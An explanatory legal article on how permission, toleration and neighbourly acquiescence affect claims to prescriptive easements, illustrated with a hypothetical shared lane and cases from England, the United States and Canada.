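# Permission, toleration and neighbourly accommodation in prescriptive easements

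## What is a prescriptive easement, and what part does permission play?

An easement is a right to make limited use of land that belongs to someone else. A right of way, the familiar kind, lets its holder walk or drive over a neighbour's land to reach his own. The right goes with the land, so it binds whoever buys the neighbour's property later. Landowners can create easements by deed, as when a farmer sells a back field and grants the buyer a way out to the road. A prescriptive easement arises without a deed, when somebody uses the land openly and without the owner's permission for a number of years fixed by law, and the owner does nothing to stop it. The owner gets no payment. *Restating the Law of Prescriptive Easements* (Lovett, 2021) describes the doctrine as turning a trespass into a permanent right against the whole world.

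Lawyers call the person who bears an easement the servient owner and the person who benefits from it the dominant owner. "Owner" and "claimant" are plainer, and they suit the stage before a court has decided whether an easement exists.

Suppose Ada owns a gravel lane that runs from the public road along the edge of her field, and her neighbour Ben has a house behind the field. Ben has driven home over the lane every day for twenty years without asking permission. Ada sees him most days and waves, as she would to anyone she knew, but she has never mentioned the lane. When she decides to close it with a gate, Ben says he has a right to keep using it. They agree about what happened but disagree about what her silence meant.

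### What the claimant must prove

Under the Washington Supreme Court's decision in *Gamboa v. Clark* (2015), a claimant must have used the land for ten years, and the use must have been open and "notorious" (in plain view), continuous, along a uniform route, and adverse to the owner. The owner must also have known of the use at a time when she could have gone to court. Other states word these requirements differently, and some add others. Inaraja Vera (2026), in *Unifying Adverse Possession and Prescription*, treats open and continuous use for the full period as the minimum, and notes that courts frequently list adversity too. In England the usual period is twenty years, under the Prescription Act 1832.

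Ben meets most of these requirements. He drives in daylight every day, past a woman who waves at him. He also keeps to one lane, so he could gain a right to drive along that strip but not to park in the field beside it.

The remaining element is adversity, by which the Washington court generally means only that the claimant had no permission. Ben's use can be adverse even if he is fond of Ada and does her lane no harm. Lovett observes that adversity is often the most intensely disputed element and often decides the outcome. It was the only issue before the court in *Gamboa*.

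### A right to use, not to own

People often confuse prescription with adverse possession, the doctrine by which someone who occupies land for long enough becomes its owner. H2O's open casebook chapter *Prescriptive Easements* gives the usual elements of adverse possession as possession that is actual, exclusive, hostile or under claim of right, open and notorious, and continuous for the statutory period. Prescription shares several of these elements, but it creates a right to use land rather than ownership of it. If Ben had fenced off the lane and kept Ada out for long enough, he might have claimed the lane itself. As it is, he can claim only a right to drive on it, and Ada can still use it in any way that does not interfere with that right.

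For the same reason, a claimant does not usually need to show exclusive use. Ben and Ada can both drive on the lane for twenty years without harming his case, whereas sharing it would normally defeat a claim to own it. Some courts still recite the word "exclusive" in easement cases. Singer (2023), in *Prescriptive easements do not actually require “exclusive” use*, calls this a mechanical holdover from adverse possession. He cites *Pyle v. Gall*, a Kansas decision of the same year, in which the state's supreme court kept the requirement but conceded that it meant no more than adverse and uninterrupted use. Some states also require an adverse possessor, but not an easement claimant, to have paid the property tax on the land.

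Inaraja Vera describes a Colorado dispute in which Jefferson County claimed both adverse possession and a prescriptive easement. Taralyn Romero bought land beside a creek and a public park, then fenced parts of an area that the county and the public had used for decades. The county sued in 2022. It argued that it owned the area under its deed or, failing that, by adverse possession, because it had used and maintained the land for more than thirty-five years. If it did not own the area, it claimed a prescriptive easement for public recreation. If only the easement claim had succeeded, Romero would have kept the title but lost the power to keep the public out. The parties settled, so no court had to choose between the claims.

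Prescriptive easements can be hard to distinguish from adverse possession. In *Mehdizadeh v. Mincer* (California, 1996), the proposed easement would have let its holder fence part of a neighbour's land and use it for landscaping and recreation. The court thought this looked more like ownership. Inaraja Vera cites such cases in arguing for merging the two doctrines and basing the requirements on how broad a right the claimant wants. For a lane that two neighbours share, though, the traditional distinction works well enough.

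### Not by force, nor stealth, nor licence

English judges ask whether Ben used the lane "as of right", which they explain with the Latin phrase *nec vi, nec clam, nec precario*. In the House of Lords case *Regina v Oxfordshire County Council and Another, Ex parte Sunningwell Parish Council* (1999) (*Sunningwell*), Lord Hoffmann translated the Latin as "not by force, nor stealth, nor the licence of the owner". The case concerned a village green, but Parliament had taken the words "as of right" in the greens statute from the law of easements and public paths, so he looked back through that law for their meaning.

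Ben would have used force if Ada had chained the lane and he had cut the chain, and stealth if he had crossed only at night with his headlights off. If he had asked and she had agreed, he would have had a licence, the legal term for permission. The word *precario* comes from *precarium*, the Roman name for a free grant of use that the grantor could end at will.

Lord Hoffmann explained the three conditions by a single idea, that in each excluded case it would be unreasonable to expect the owner to resist the use. Nobody should gain a right by force, an owner cannot object to a use she does not know about, and an owner who has consented for the time being has nothing to object to. In the remaining cases, the owner knew or could have known of the use and let it continue.

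"As of right" is a confusing expression because it does not mean that Ben had a right. If he already had one, he would not need prescription. In the House of Lords case *Regina v. City of Sunderland (Respondents) ex parte Beresford (FC) Appellant* (2003) (*Beresford*), Lord Walker mentioned the suggestion that the phrase means something closer to "as if of right". Ben must have driven over the lane as a person with a right of way would have. Very occasional use may not qualify, since Lord Hoffmann accepted in *Sunningwell* that some use is too trivial and sporadic to look like the exercise of a right.

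### Two explanations for the rule

Courts have relied mainly on two theories to explain why twenty years of trespass should end in a lawful right. Under the first, the rule is a time limit. Ada could have sued Ben for crossing her land, and an owner who lets the whole period pass loses the power to sue. Washington's requirement that the owner knew of the use while she was able to enforce her rights fits this theory. Under the second, the law presumes a lost grant, meaning that a use nobody has resisted for so long must have begun with a proper deed that has since gone missing.

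English judges worked with presumed grants for centuries, as Lord Hoffmann recounts in *Sunningwell*. They began by presuming that an owner had made a grant before 1189, the year Richard I came to the throne. Eventually nobody could prove use going back that far, so judges told juries that they might presume use since 1189 from use within living memory, and later from twenty years' use, a figure borrowed from the Limitation Act 1623. An owner could still win by showing that the right could not have existed in 1189, for instance because the building it served was newer than that. Judges responded by presuming a "lost modern grant", one that an owner had made after 1189 and the parties had since lost.

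Chief Justice Cockburn complained in 1867 that juries had to find such a document although nobody in court "had the shadow of a belief" in it. Parliament had already intervened for easements with the Prescription Act 1832. Under the Act, an owner could no longer defeat twenty years' enjoyment merely by showing that the use had begun before those twenty years but within legal memory, though she could still defeat it on other grounds, including permission.

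Both theories have gaps. A time limit explains why Ada can no longer sue, but it does not by itself explain why Ben should have a right he can enforce against the next owner of her field. The lost grant does explain that, but it relies on a deed that everyone knows is imaginary. Inaraja Vera reports that American courts have mostly abandoned the lost grant. They rely on the time limit and a third idea, acquisitive prescription, under which long use itself creates the right or cures a defect in it.

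Ada's silence also matters for a different reason under each theory. If the rule is a time limit, her silence is a failure to act, but if the rule presumes a grant, it is evidence, because the court supposes she did not object because she knew that Ben was entitled to drive there. Tiffany combines the two ideas in *The Law Of Real Property and Other Interests In Land*, an American treatise. He writes that when someone uses land without permission and the owner fails to interfere, the law takes the owner's acquiescence as conclusive evidence that the use is rightful. The law does this to prevent litigation and to spare people the difficulty of proving title after many years.

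### What Ben believes

In England, it would not matter whether Ben knew he had no right to use the lane or wrongly thought it was a public road. The villagers in *Sunningwell* had walked dogs, flown kites and tobogganed on a church field of about ten acres. The county council refused to register the field as a green because the villagers had not believed that the right belonged to the village alone. It was following a 1996 Court of Appeal decision that required an honest belief of that sort. The House of Lords held that decision to be wrong.

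Lord Hoffmann argued from the theory of prescription. Because the right rests on the owner's acquiescence, the test is how the use would have looked to her, and the user's actual state of mind is "plainly irrelevant". He added that where a right takes twenty years to arise, users in the early years can hardly have much confidence that it exists, yet those years still count.

Washington has the same rule. In *Dunbar v. Heinrich* (1980), the claimant had mistaken private land for public land, and Justice Williams wrote for the court that a claimant establishes adverse use by acts, not beliefs. An order published by the Vermont Judiciary repeats his sentence. The landowner in the Vermont case, Glode, had produced a letter in which Aprel Woods denied any intention of claiming or using property that was not hers, but this did not persuade the court. ELR's summary of *Felgenhauer v. Soni* (2004),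 a California dispute over deliveries to a restaurant, explains that "claim of right", a phrase the state's courts use, means use without the owner's permission, though it sounds like a state of mind.

Oregon courts have given more weight to the claimant's belief. In *Wels v. Hippe*, a man had driven for ten years on an existing dirt road across his neighbours' land, mistakenly believing he had a right to. The Oregon Court of Appeals (2015) accepted his testimony about this mistake as support for a finding of adverse use. On review, the Oregon Supreme Court (2016) set a stricter test for existing roads. The claimant must show either that he interfered with the owners' own use or that he acted under a claim of right that they knew about. So a claimant's belief can help him in Oregon, but only if the owners knew of his claim. Ben never got in Ada's way and never told her he thought the lane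 was his to use, so he would probably lose there even if he believed he had that right.

### The trespasser and the guest

Lord Walker stated the odd result of these rules in *Beresford*. A trespasser who behaves peaceably and openly is on the way to acquiring a right, while a visitor who comes with the owner's permission is unlikely to acquire one. Ben was therefore better off for not asking. If he had asked Ada about the lane on the first morning and she had said "of course", he could have driven the same route for the same twenty years and still had only a permission that she could withdraw.

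The same oddity affects owners. Lord Walker compared a landowner whose sign reads "Private Land - Keep Out", and whom the public ignores, with one whose notice gives the public leave to walk there until further notice. The friendlier notice protects its owner better, because people who enter under it have permission. (He was comparing the signs on the question of permission only. Someone who pushes on against an owner's resistance may fail for a different reason, that he used force.)

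Ada put up no sign, gave no permission and made no complaint, so whether Ben may keep driving depends on how a court interprets her inaction. In England he would probably win. Lord Walker said that a landowner who "suffered in silence" would be treated as having acquiesced, and prescription requires acquiescence. Ada's best hope would be to show that the wave gave Ben permission. Lord Walker also said that in a small village a nod or a wave can give permission if one person means it that way and the other understands it, so a wave meant only as a greeting would not help her.

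Ben would probably lose in Washington, even though he has driven for 20 years and the law requires only ten. In a case before the Washington Supreme Court, the Gamboas had used a gravel road, mostly on the Clarks' land, as their driveway. Each family knew what the other was doing, and neither objected until they fell out in 2008 over dogs and irrigation. The court thought it reasonable to infer that the Clarks had let their neighbours use the road out of "neighborly acquiescence". It treated this acquiescence as permission, whereas Lord Walker had used the word to mean almost the opposite of consent.

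## Why does permitted use not become a right?

If Ben had asked Ada for permission on his first morning and she had agreed, twenty years of driving would not have given him an easement. English judges usually explain this with the word *precario*, which still has much of its Roman meaning.

### From Rome to Burrows v Lang

In the House of Lords in *Beresford*, Lord Rodger traced the word's history to the Roman *precarium*, which covered goods as well as land. It was informal and rested on the grantor's goodwill, "whether more or less enthusiastic". Usually someone had asked for it, as the name suggests (*precari* means to beg or pray). But the grantor had to do something, so an owner who merely put up with a neighbour's use had granted nothing. Lord Rodger thought English law makes the same distinction.

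The praetor, a Roman magistrate, made orders to protect from interference anyone who had taken possession of land, or started work on it, without force, stealth or *precarium*. Bracton's thirteenth-century treatise on English law applies the same three conditions to easements gained by long use, and explains *precario* as *de gratia*, by favour. Mr Justice Farwell considered that passage in *Burrows v Lang* (1901), a case about a watercourse, and defined "precarious" as "that which depends, not on right, but on the will of another person."

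Farwell's definition of permission is narrower than the everyday one, because it covers only permission that the owner can withdraw. In *Beresford*, Lord Scott imagined a landowner who puts up a notice reading "The public may use this path as a public highway". He thought people who then walked there would be doing so as of right, even though they had the owner's permission, because the owner had told them they could use the path permanently. He took the same view of a buyer who has paid in full for an easement but never received the deed. Ada's "of course" was a neighbourly favour with no promise about the future, so it falls well within Farwell's definition.

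### Why a favour does not ripen

By asking, Ben accepted that Ada could say no. He drives over the lane because she agreed, and he will have to stop if she changes her mind. A person with a right of way doesn't need anyone's agreement, so Ben is not using the lane as someone with that right would.

In 1903, Lord Halsbury described the right that a claimant must assert as one exercised "against the will" of the owner. Lord Justice Parker explained in *Mills v Silver* (1991) that this phrase could mean no more than use without the owner's licence or objection. Otherwise, a claimant would have to prove that the owner had contested the right, and that proof would defeat the claim.

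The permission also means that Ben does Ada no wrong, so she has no claim against him. If prescription is a time limit on suing trespassers, there is no claim to which it could apply. As Lord Hoffmann observed in *Sunningwell*, she has nothing to object to either.

The theory of the lost grant leads to the same result, since judges who know that Ada said "of course" don't need to suppose a missing deed to explain why she put up with the traffic. In *Rose v. Krieser* (2002), the Ontario Court of Appeal distinguished documents that grant a permanent right from documents that give permission. The first kind makes prescription unnecessary because Ben can rely on the document itself, while the second defeats his claim because it shows that he never used the lane as of right.

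This reasoning concerns what Ada did and could have done. But Ben may have built his life around the lane, and twenty years of driving on it with permission can create expectations as strong as twenty years of trespass. If the law protects these expectations, it does so through separate rules that apply when someone has relied on an owner's word.

### Fifteen shillings a year

In *Gardner v Hodgson's Kingston Brewery Co* (1903), the House of Lords decided that a person who pays for access does not have a better claim than one who gets it free. The claimant's premises had only one way in for carts and horses, through the yard of the inn next door. She and the previous owners had used it for well over forty years and had paid the innkeeper fifteen shillings a year.

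Their Lordships asked what the money was for, and the most likely answer was that it acknowledged the innkeeper's title to the yard. Lord Lindley described the arrangement as "a succession of yearly licences", which the parties had perhaps not stated every year but which were "implied and assumed and paid for". So the claimant could show more than forty years of use, all of it by permission.

Lord Halsbury recognised that the woman who paid the innkeeper to use the way could say she had bought a right, and he thought the arguments about this involved "a certain play upon words". If the innkeeper had shut her out in the middle of a year she had paid for, she could have sued him for breach of contract. She would have recovered damages, but she would still have had no right to the way itself, because the innkeeper could withdraw the permission behind the contract.

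*Gardner* also shows how far English law had moved from its Roman model. A *precarium* was free and lasted only while the owner was willing. The claimant in *Gardner* paid, but the judges cared about whether her use depended on the owner's continuing willingness. Her annual payment was good evidence that it did, because people don't pay each year for a right they already hold permanently. They might pay once, in full, for a permanent right, which is why Lord Scott's buyer is in a different position. If Ben brings Ada a bottle of whisky every Christmas "for the lane", he risks having done what the claimant in *Gardner* did, but not if the bottle is simply a Christmas present.

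### Words, gestures and requests

Ada can give permission in speech or writing, or by her conduct. In *Beresford*, Lord Walker used the example of a man at a gate who takes an entrance fee and lets the visitor through. Both understand that the visitor has permission to enter. Leaving a gate or even a front door open can also give permission, as can the nod or wave he mentioned in connection with villages. Lawyers often call this implied permission, but Lord Walker preferred, "at the risk of pedantry", to call it consent expressed by non-verbal means.

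Lord Bingham added that an owner who closes her land on occasional days, or whenever she wants it for herself, makes it plain that people come in on other days because she lets them. So Ada could chain off the lane every New Year's Day, with Ben's knowledge, to strengthen her case that he uses it by permission the rest of the year.

An owner does not give permission merely by making land easier to use. In *Beresford*, local people had played games and walked dogs for more than twenty years on a grassy sports area in Washington, a town in north-east England. Its successive public owners had mown the grass and put in benches for 1,100 spectators. Sunderland City Council argued that these acts amounted to permission, but the Law Lords disagreed. Lord Rodger pointed out that an owner might cut the grass simply because she cared how the place looked, and that encouraging an activity does not show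 that it takes place only by permission the owner could withdraw. By the same reasoning, Ada does not give Ben permission by filling the potholes.

Permission need not follow a request, although the Roman kind usually did. Lord Walker's friendly notice to the public protects an owner even if nobody has asked for anything. A request still matters as evidence, because somebody who asks whether he may cross admits that the owner could refuse. But a request to clear an obstruction can be evidence that the user is claiming a right. In the Supreme Court of Nova Scotia's *Armour Developments Ltd. v. Manga Hotels (Halifax) Inc* (2016), an office building's fire exit opened onto a vacant lot behind a hotel. The building's staff sometimes found the door obstructed and asked the hotel to clear it, and the hotel always did. The hotel's owner argued that it had permitted the use as a neighbourly gesture.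 Justice Lynch found no evidence of permission, and she counted the requests in the claimant's favour, as assertions of a right to get out.

### Is "never" too strong?

Under the Prescription Act 1832, Ada's "of course" defeats Ben's claim after twenty years but may not after forty, although nothing in the reasoning so far suggests that its effect should end. Section 2 sets these two periods for rights of way. After twenty years, the owner can still rely on permission, even if she gave it only orally. After forty, the right becomes "absolute and indefeasible" unless the claimant enjoyed it by a consent expressly given "by deed or writing".

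Suppose Ada agreed on the doorstep to let Ben use her lane, and both then forgot the conversation and carried on as if he needed no permission. Ada wins if they go to court after twenty years, but after forty-one she can no longer rely on the conversation and Ben can have his easement. If she had put a note through his door reading "You may use my lane for the time being", she would win on either date. The Act doesn't explain the difference, but a plausible reason is that after forty years it is hard to find anyone who can testify to what two people said, whereas a note may survive.

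Suppose that Ada repeats her permission aloud every New Year. If *Gardner* is right, Ben loses even after forty-one years. The claimant there had used the way for more than forty years, but lost because the judges inferred yearly licences from her payments. Section 2 gives the forty-year right only to a way "so enjoyed", which refers back to enjoyment by a person "claiming right thereto". Somebody who accepts fresh leave each January is not claiming a right, so the rule about writing does not apply to him. Lord Macnaghten also read the Act narrowly in *Gardner*. Parliament had called it an Act for shortening the time of prescription in certain cases, and "really", he said, "it did nothing more".

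Under the Prescription Act's section on light to windows, by comparison, a claimant does not have to show use as of right, as Getzler notes in *Lord Tenterden's 1832 Prescription Act*. Twenty years' use without interruption is enough, unless there was written consent. On that wording, a neighbour's spoken permission for a window would apparently not defeat the claim, even if it were repeated every year for twenty years.

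A claim to a right of way is difficult to judge when the owner gave permission once, long ago, and both sides still take it for granted. In *Jones v Price and Morgan* (1992), one farmer had given another permission to bring sheep along a farm track and had not expressly renewed it. The trial judge found that the two sides, "then on good terms", had a tacit understanding that the permission was still in force whenever they arranged to move the sheep. The Court of Appeal held that such an understanding defeats a claim under the 1832 Act. According to Estates Gazette, it also held that spoken permission given within the prescriptive period prevents use from being as of right.

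This limits the forty-year rule, which helps Ben only if Ada gave permission at the outset and both later stopped behaving as though he needed it. But neighbours who have not mentioned a lane for forty years may have forgotten the permission, or they may be so sure of it that they see no need to mention it. These cases look the same from the outside, so a judge deciding between them decades later will rely on small details, such as whether Ben ever rang ahead before a delivery.

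Even forty years' use does not always create an "absolute and indefeasible" right. According to Estates Gazette, the Court of Appeal in *Housden v Wimbledon Conservators* regarded itself as bound by older cases under which such use fails if the owner had no legal power to grant the easement.

### The last years count most

Under section 4 of the Act, the twenty or forty years must be the ones immediately before the lawsuit. A claimant with many years of past use can therefore lose because of something recent. Getzler cites *Llewellyn v. Lorey* (2011), in which the English Court of Appeal dealt with consent given after twenty years of use. He writes that such consent may retroactively turn the earlier use into permitted use for the purposes of the Act. He finds this curious, and it is hard on claimants who accept consent out of politeness. Ben might drive for twenty-five years without permission,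 accept a kind letter of consent from Ada in the twenty-sixth, and so lose his claim under the Act.

The claimant could instead rely on the doctrine of lost modern grant, which survives alongside the Prescription Act 1832. Any unbroken twenty years of use is enough, however long ago it ended. But the forty-year rule about writing applies only under the Act, so spoken permission defeats a claim of lost modern grant however long the use lasted.

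In 2011 the Law Commission, the official body that proposes law reform in England and Wales, recommended that Parliament replace all the existing methods with one. As Oxford University Press' *The law Commission Report LC237* sets out, an easement would arise after twenty years' continuous qualifying use, with no second period. Section 2 was still in force in May 2024.

### Half a century of parking

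Many Canadian provinces copied the 1832 Act almost word for word. Nova Scotia has since replaced the forty-year period with one of twenty-five years. Ontario kept both periods, in a single sentence that Aaron (2009) counts at 186 words in *'Tortuous' property law section needs legislative adjustment*. Aaron, a Toronto property lawyer, wrote the column about a case in which a man lost his parking space because of that sentence and a helpful neighbour.

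*Kaminskas v. Storm* (2009), decided by the Ontario Court of Appeal, concerned a single-car driveway between two houses in Niagara Falls. John Kaminskas parked on the driveway, which ran three feet over the boundary onto land that Ross and Harriet Angiers had owned since 1950. Mr Angiers recalled that the neighbours were already using the driveway when he arrived, and he and a later neighbour paved it together. In 1991, before buying his house, Kaminskas asked the Angiers for a letter about the driveway, and Mr Angiers signed one consenting to its "full use". Fifteen years later the Angiers sold to Larry and Joan Storm, who wanted to build a fence and a kerb along the boundary. Kaminskas had nowhere else on his property to park, and the city did not allow parking on that part of the street.

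Justice Tucker, who heard the case first, found for Kaminskas. In her view, forty years had already run by 1991, so the right existed before the letter and the use no longer needed Mr Angiers's permission.

The Court of Appeal disagreed. Justice Blair pointed out that under Ontario's Act, as under the English one, the period runs back from the lawsuit. Kaminskas went to court in early 2007, so both the twenty-year and forty-year periods include the 1991 letter. Because the letter was in writing, it defeated the claim under either one.

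Kaminskas's remaining claim was lost modern grant, for which any twenty-year period would do, including 1950 to 1970. It failed because of evidence from his own witness, Mr Angiers, who had said in a sworn statement that he and his wife "had always given permission" to the owners next door. Nobody cross-examined him. Justice Blair accepted his evidence and held that the whole half-century of parking had been by permission, which before 1991 was presumably spoken.

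The judgment is not quite consistent about whether spoken permission defeats the statutory claim. Justice Blair first stated that only written permission can defeat forty years' use under the Act, but then held that the Angiers' spoken permission defeated Kaminskas's claim under the Act too. *Gardner* and *Jones* suggest how to reconcile the two. The Angiers had "always" given permission, so it was a continuing permission, and people who park under a continuing permission are not claiming a right. Justice Blair did not explain this, and did not need to because he had the letter.

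He conceded that the result might seem unfair to Kaminskas, because everyone except the Storms and their family had been content with the arrangement for at least fifty-six years. If Mr Angiers had sworn that he and his wife knew about the parking and never objected, Kaminskas would probably have had his easement by 1970, and the letter would have come two decades too late to take it away.

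## When does a permission stop protecting the owner?

Suppose again that Ada said "of course" on the first morning. Ben has no easement after twenty years, but her answer may not protect her for ever. He could reject her permission and claim a right to use the lane. Either of them could sell their land. He could start using the lane for things she never agreed to. A court might find that she had meant to give him a permanent right but failed to write it down. And if he has spent heavily in reliance on her answer, a court might refuse to let her withdraw her permission.

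### Telling the owner

American courts generally assume that a use which began with permission continues with permission. In *Durand v. Leigh* (1961), the New York Appellate Division repeated the usual rule that a use "permissive in its inception" stays permissive until the claimant makes "a distinct and positive assertion of a right hostile to the owner" and the owner learns of it. The permitted years don't count towards the prescriptive period. In Minnesota, *Aldrich v. Dunn* requires the claimant to keep using the land for the whole period after the assertion. If Washington courts apply the rule in the same way, and Ben announces in the nineteenth year that he has a right to the lane, he must drive on it for another ten years.

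Ada must also actually hear the announcement. An owner can ordinarily lose to a trespasser she never noticed if she could have noticed him, but courts give more protection to an owner who has granted permission. *Hamann v. Brimm*, an Oregon decision of 1975, relied on the first *Restatement of Property*, an influential summary of American law, under which rejecting a permission does not make the use adverse merely because the owner has a reasonable opportunity to find out about the rejection. A Georgia statute requires "an adverse claim and actual notice to the other party". *McGregor, et al. v River Pond Farm, LLC*, from Iowa State University's Center for Agricultural Law and Taxation, reports that in 2011 a Georgia appeal court set aside a prescriptive easement because the special master who heard the case had not considered this statute.

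The strictness makes sense because Ada agreed to let Ben drive over her lane, and his driving looks the same whatever he now thinks about his rights. When she sees a stranger driving over it, by contrast, she can tell that he is using it without her agreement.

The assertion can be mild. Judge Marshall (1946), in *Maestas v. Maestas*, described two brothers in New Mexico, Pedro and Gorgonio. A narrow strip of land separated Pedro's house from his corral, chicken house and toilet, and he had walked across it since 1917 or 1918. Gorgonio acquired the strip in 1927 and set up a post there two or three years later. Pedro told him to take it out because it was in the way and the household came and went there. Gorgonio refused. Pedro left the post alone to avoid trouble and kept crossing beside it until 1942, when Gorgonio began a fence that would have forced him to walk a quarter of a mile to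 his outbuildings.

The court held that even if Pedro had crossed by permission before the argument, his words had started the ten-year period. His account of the conversation was uncontradicted, but it could be read as a brother's complaint about a post. Although he lost that argument, he won the easement. The judges may have found it easier to rule for him because they also thought his crossings had looked like the exercise of a right from the beginning.

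In *Williams v. Fears*, the claimants and the farmer before them had used a road for more than twenty years without ever telling the owner that they had a right to it. A ditch cut off about eight acres of Johnny Houston's farm in Arkansas. In about 1944, his neighbour Jesse Fears let him cut a gap in a fence and make a road across the Fears land to reach them. Houston used the road every planting and harvest until 1959, when he sold the farm to Tommy Williams and others. Williams kept using the road, cleared brush and pushed earth onto it with a bulldozer blade. In 1967 he suggested to Fears's son Troy that they put in some drainage together, and Troy replied that he wanted to close the road.

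Justice Brown (1970), in *Williams v. Fears*, found no notice of a hostile claim in any of this. One witness remembered a dispute at the road in 1953, after which Houston went to his house and came out with a shotgun, but the witness was on a tractor and could not hear what the two men said. Houston also believed, when he got the road, that using it for seven years, the Arkansas period, would make it his. But Troy Fears testified that neither Houston nor Williams had ever told him they claimed such a right, and nobody contradicted him.

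So Ben gains nothing by filling potholes, trimming the hedge or telling his wife that the lane is theirs. In New Mexico, he might start the period running if Ada started digging a hole for a gatepost and he told her she couldn't put it there because it was his way in. Ada would then know that he no longer accepted her permission, and she would have ten years to do something about it.

### When somebody sells

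The owner in *Maestas* heard the objection, but the English Court of Appeal held in 2011 that the period can start without either side noticing (*London Tara Hotel Ltd v Kensington Close Hotel Ltd*, reported in Estates Gazette). Tara owned a private road between its London hotel and the neighbouring Kensington Close. In 1973 it signed a licence allowing the company that then owned the Kensington Close to use the road "from year to year". The company was to pay £1 a year if Tara demanded it, to acknowledge that it used the road under the licence, but Tara never did.

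The licence was personal to that company. In 1980 the Kensington Close passed to another company in the same group, and the hotel's suppliers and guests went on using the road. Tara's managers knew there was some sort of agreement but did not realise that it covered only one company. Nobody appears to have thought about the document until 2006, after the hotel had changed hands twice more. In 2007 Tara told the latest owner to stop trespassing.

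Lord Neuberger held that the licence had ended in 1980, because Tara had chosen to grant it only for as long as the same companies owned the two hotels. The later use was neither forcible nor secret, and Tara had not permitted it, so the new owners gained a right of way after twenty years. Tara's mistaken belief that the old licence still applied did not amount to a new one.

Tara argued that it could hardly have acquiesced in a trespass when everything it saw was consistent with the licence it had granted. Lord Justice Lewison was "very attracted" by the argument, and remarked that the law of prescription "does not require a land owner to be a sleuth". But he thought the Supreme Court had ruled it out in 2010, in a case about a village green at Redcar. Once a claimant has shown use without force, stealth or permission, an English court does not ask whether a reasonable owner would have realised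 that the claimant was asserting a right.

Tara also tried to argue that it had tacitly given the new owner fresh permission. The two hotels were on good terms, and when one was overbooked the other took its guests. Tara had abandoned this argument at trial, so the court would not let it revive the point on appeal. Lord Neuberger thought the argument would probably have failed anyway, because Tara had done nothing after 1980 to communicate permission to anyone.

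He did not think the result unjust, because an owner who has granted a personal licence need only check "every eighteen years or so" that the same person still owns the land next door. Tara could also have demanded the £1 fee. Still, the decision is uncomfortable for owners who take care to put permissions in writing, since a licence to "the owner for the time being of the Kensington Close Hotel" might well have protected Tara for as long as it chose.

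Courts in the United States disagree about whether a sale ends a permission. The Washington Court of Appeals considered the question in *Miller v. Anderson* (1998), an adverse possession case. A Mr Tuttle had used part of his neighbours' land with permission, then sold his own property in 1973. The trial judge held that the sale had revoked the permission, reasoning much as Lord Neuberger later would. The Court of Appeals reversed that decision, holding that permission survives a sale by the person who has it, though a sale by the owner who gave it can end it.

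In Pennsylvania, a permission ends when either neighbour sells. *Sterner v. Freed* (1990) concerned a shared driveway whose use the owner had permitted. The permission ended when that owner sold in 1962, and the court approved an earlier ruling that a sale of the other property has the same effect. In Oregon, by contrast, *Hamann* treated a permission as still in force under later owners of the burdened land until they revoked it in 1973. In *Durand*, too, an agreement between earlier owners of the two properties had given the permission, and it still defeated the claim. The permission need not come from an owner. *Engel v. Carlson*, from Iowa State University's Center for Agricultural Law and Taxation, summarises a 2008 Nebraska case in which permission from a former owner's tenant was enough.

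The case for ending permission on a sale is that a favour is personal. Ada agreed to let Ben drive past her window, but she might have answered a haulage contractor differently, and a buyer of her field has not agreed to anything. Ending the permission does not stop the driving, however. If the neighbours go on as before, the rule that frees the buyer from Ada's promise also exposes the buyer to a prescriptive claim that Ada never faced.

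Suppose Ben sells his house to Cara, who drives up the lane from the day she moves in and never mentions it to Ada. If Ada's "of course" was a favour to Ben alone, Cara will have a right of way under English law after twenty years. In Washington, under the reasoning in *Miller*, the permission Ada gave Ben still covers Cara's use. Ada can protect herself under either rule by telling Cara when they first meet that she is welcome to use the lane for now.

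### More than she agreed to

Tara's licence also did not allow coaches, a limit everyone overlooked. Coaches had begun using the road by the late 1970s, while the original company still owned the Kensington Close, and they continued to use it until 2007 without objection from Tara.

Both judges who gave full reasons thought this weakened Tara's case, because an owner who saw coaches on a road she had licensed only for other traffic would have asked what was going on. Maitland Chambers' digest of the case, *London Tara Hotel Ltd v Kensington Close Hotel Ltd*, gives this as a reason why the use was not secret. Lord Justice Lewison admitted that the question might have been difficult if the new owners had kept exactly to the terms of the licence. The strictest reading of *London Tara*, under which a forgotten sale is always enough to end the owner's protection, may therefore go further than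 the facts required.

The hotel gained a right of way that covered coaches and construction vehicles. Tara argued that the coach drivers were independent contractors who used the road for their own convenience. The court rejected this because the drivers were taking guests to and from the hotel with the managers' knowledge, so their journeys counted in the hotel's favour.

American courts accept that a use can go beyond the owner's permission and become hostile, but they require the change to be plain to the owner. *Miller* requires a use "beyond that permitted" that gives notice of hostility. In *Williams v. Fears*, the claimants pointed out that Houston had used the road to reach a house as well as his fields, while they did not use the house. Justice Brown saw "no drastic difference", because Houston and the claimants had both used the road mainly to take farm machinery in and crops out.

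If Ben opens a guest house and minibuses start coming up the lane, it will matter what Ada's "of course" covered. He had asked whether he could drive home. Ada could say that she gave him a general permission to come and go, visitors included, and a court might well agree, since people don't word a doorstep conversation as carefully as a legal document. Her vagueness would then help her, because the minibuses would be using the lane with her permission. If she had said "your own car only", the minibuses would have lacked permission from the first day, and in England their use could eventually create a prescriptive right, even though Ben still drove his own car there by permission.

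### A right that nobody wrote down

Ada might instead have meant to give Ben more than a favour, and replied, "You'll have a right of way over it, and so will whoever lives there after you. We must get a solicitor to write it up." They never have it written up. Easements generally require a written document, so her words do not create one, and at first sight Ben has only a permission that she can withdraw.

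The *Restatement (Third) of Property: Servitudes* (2000) gives Ben another argument. ("Servitude" is its general word for easements and similar burdens on land.) Under section 2.16, a prescriptive right can arise from adverse use, or from use under the terms of a servitude that the parties intended to create but created imperfectly. To rely on the second kind, Ben would still have to use the lane openly and continuously for the full period, but he would not have to show that he lacked Ada's consent.

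In *Segura v. Van Dien*, Judge Zamora (2014) adopted this second kind for New Mexico. In 1996 two couples, the Seguras and the Duncans, owned neighbouring plots with no houses or driveway. They agreed to build a shared driveway, chose its position together and split the cost. In 1999 they moved it and split the cost again. They meant to put the agreement in writing but never did. In 2006 the Duncans sold their plot to Terry Van Dien and Nina Lauerman, whose deed did not mention the driveway. In 2010 Van Dien wrote to Lisa Segura that he would close it.

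The new owners argued that Segura could not have a prescriptive easement because her use had never been adverse. That would have been a good argument under *Maestas* if the driveway had been a simple favour, since she had made no hostile assertion to the Duncans. But everyone accepted that the Duncans had intended to grant an easement, and the court held that she had acquired one by using the driveway under that intended grant for ten years.

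The *Restatement* justifies this by treating prescription as a way to cure defects in title. The law requires a document partly because people's words may not show what they intended. If two neighbours "act as though they have been successful" in creating a right for the whole period, their conduct provides the evidence that the missing document would have given. A favour does not provide this evidence, because the neighbours would behave the same way if they both thought Ada could end it at any time.

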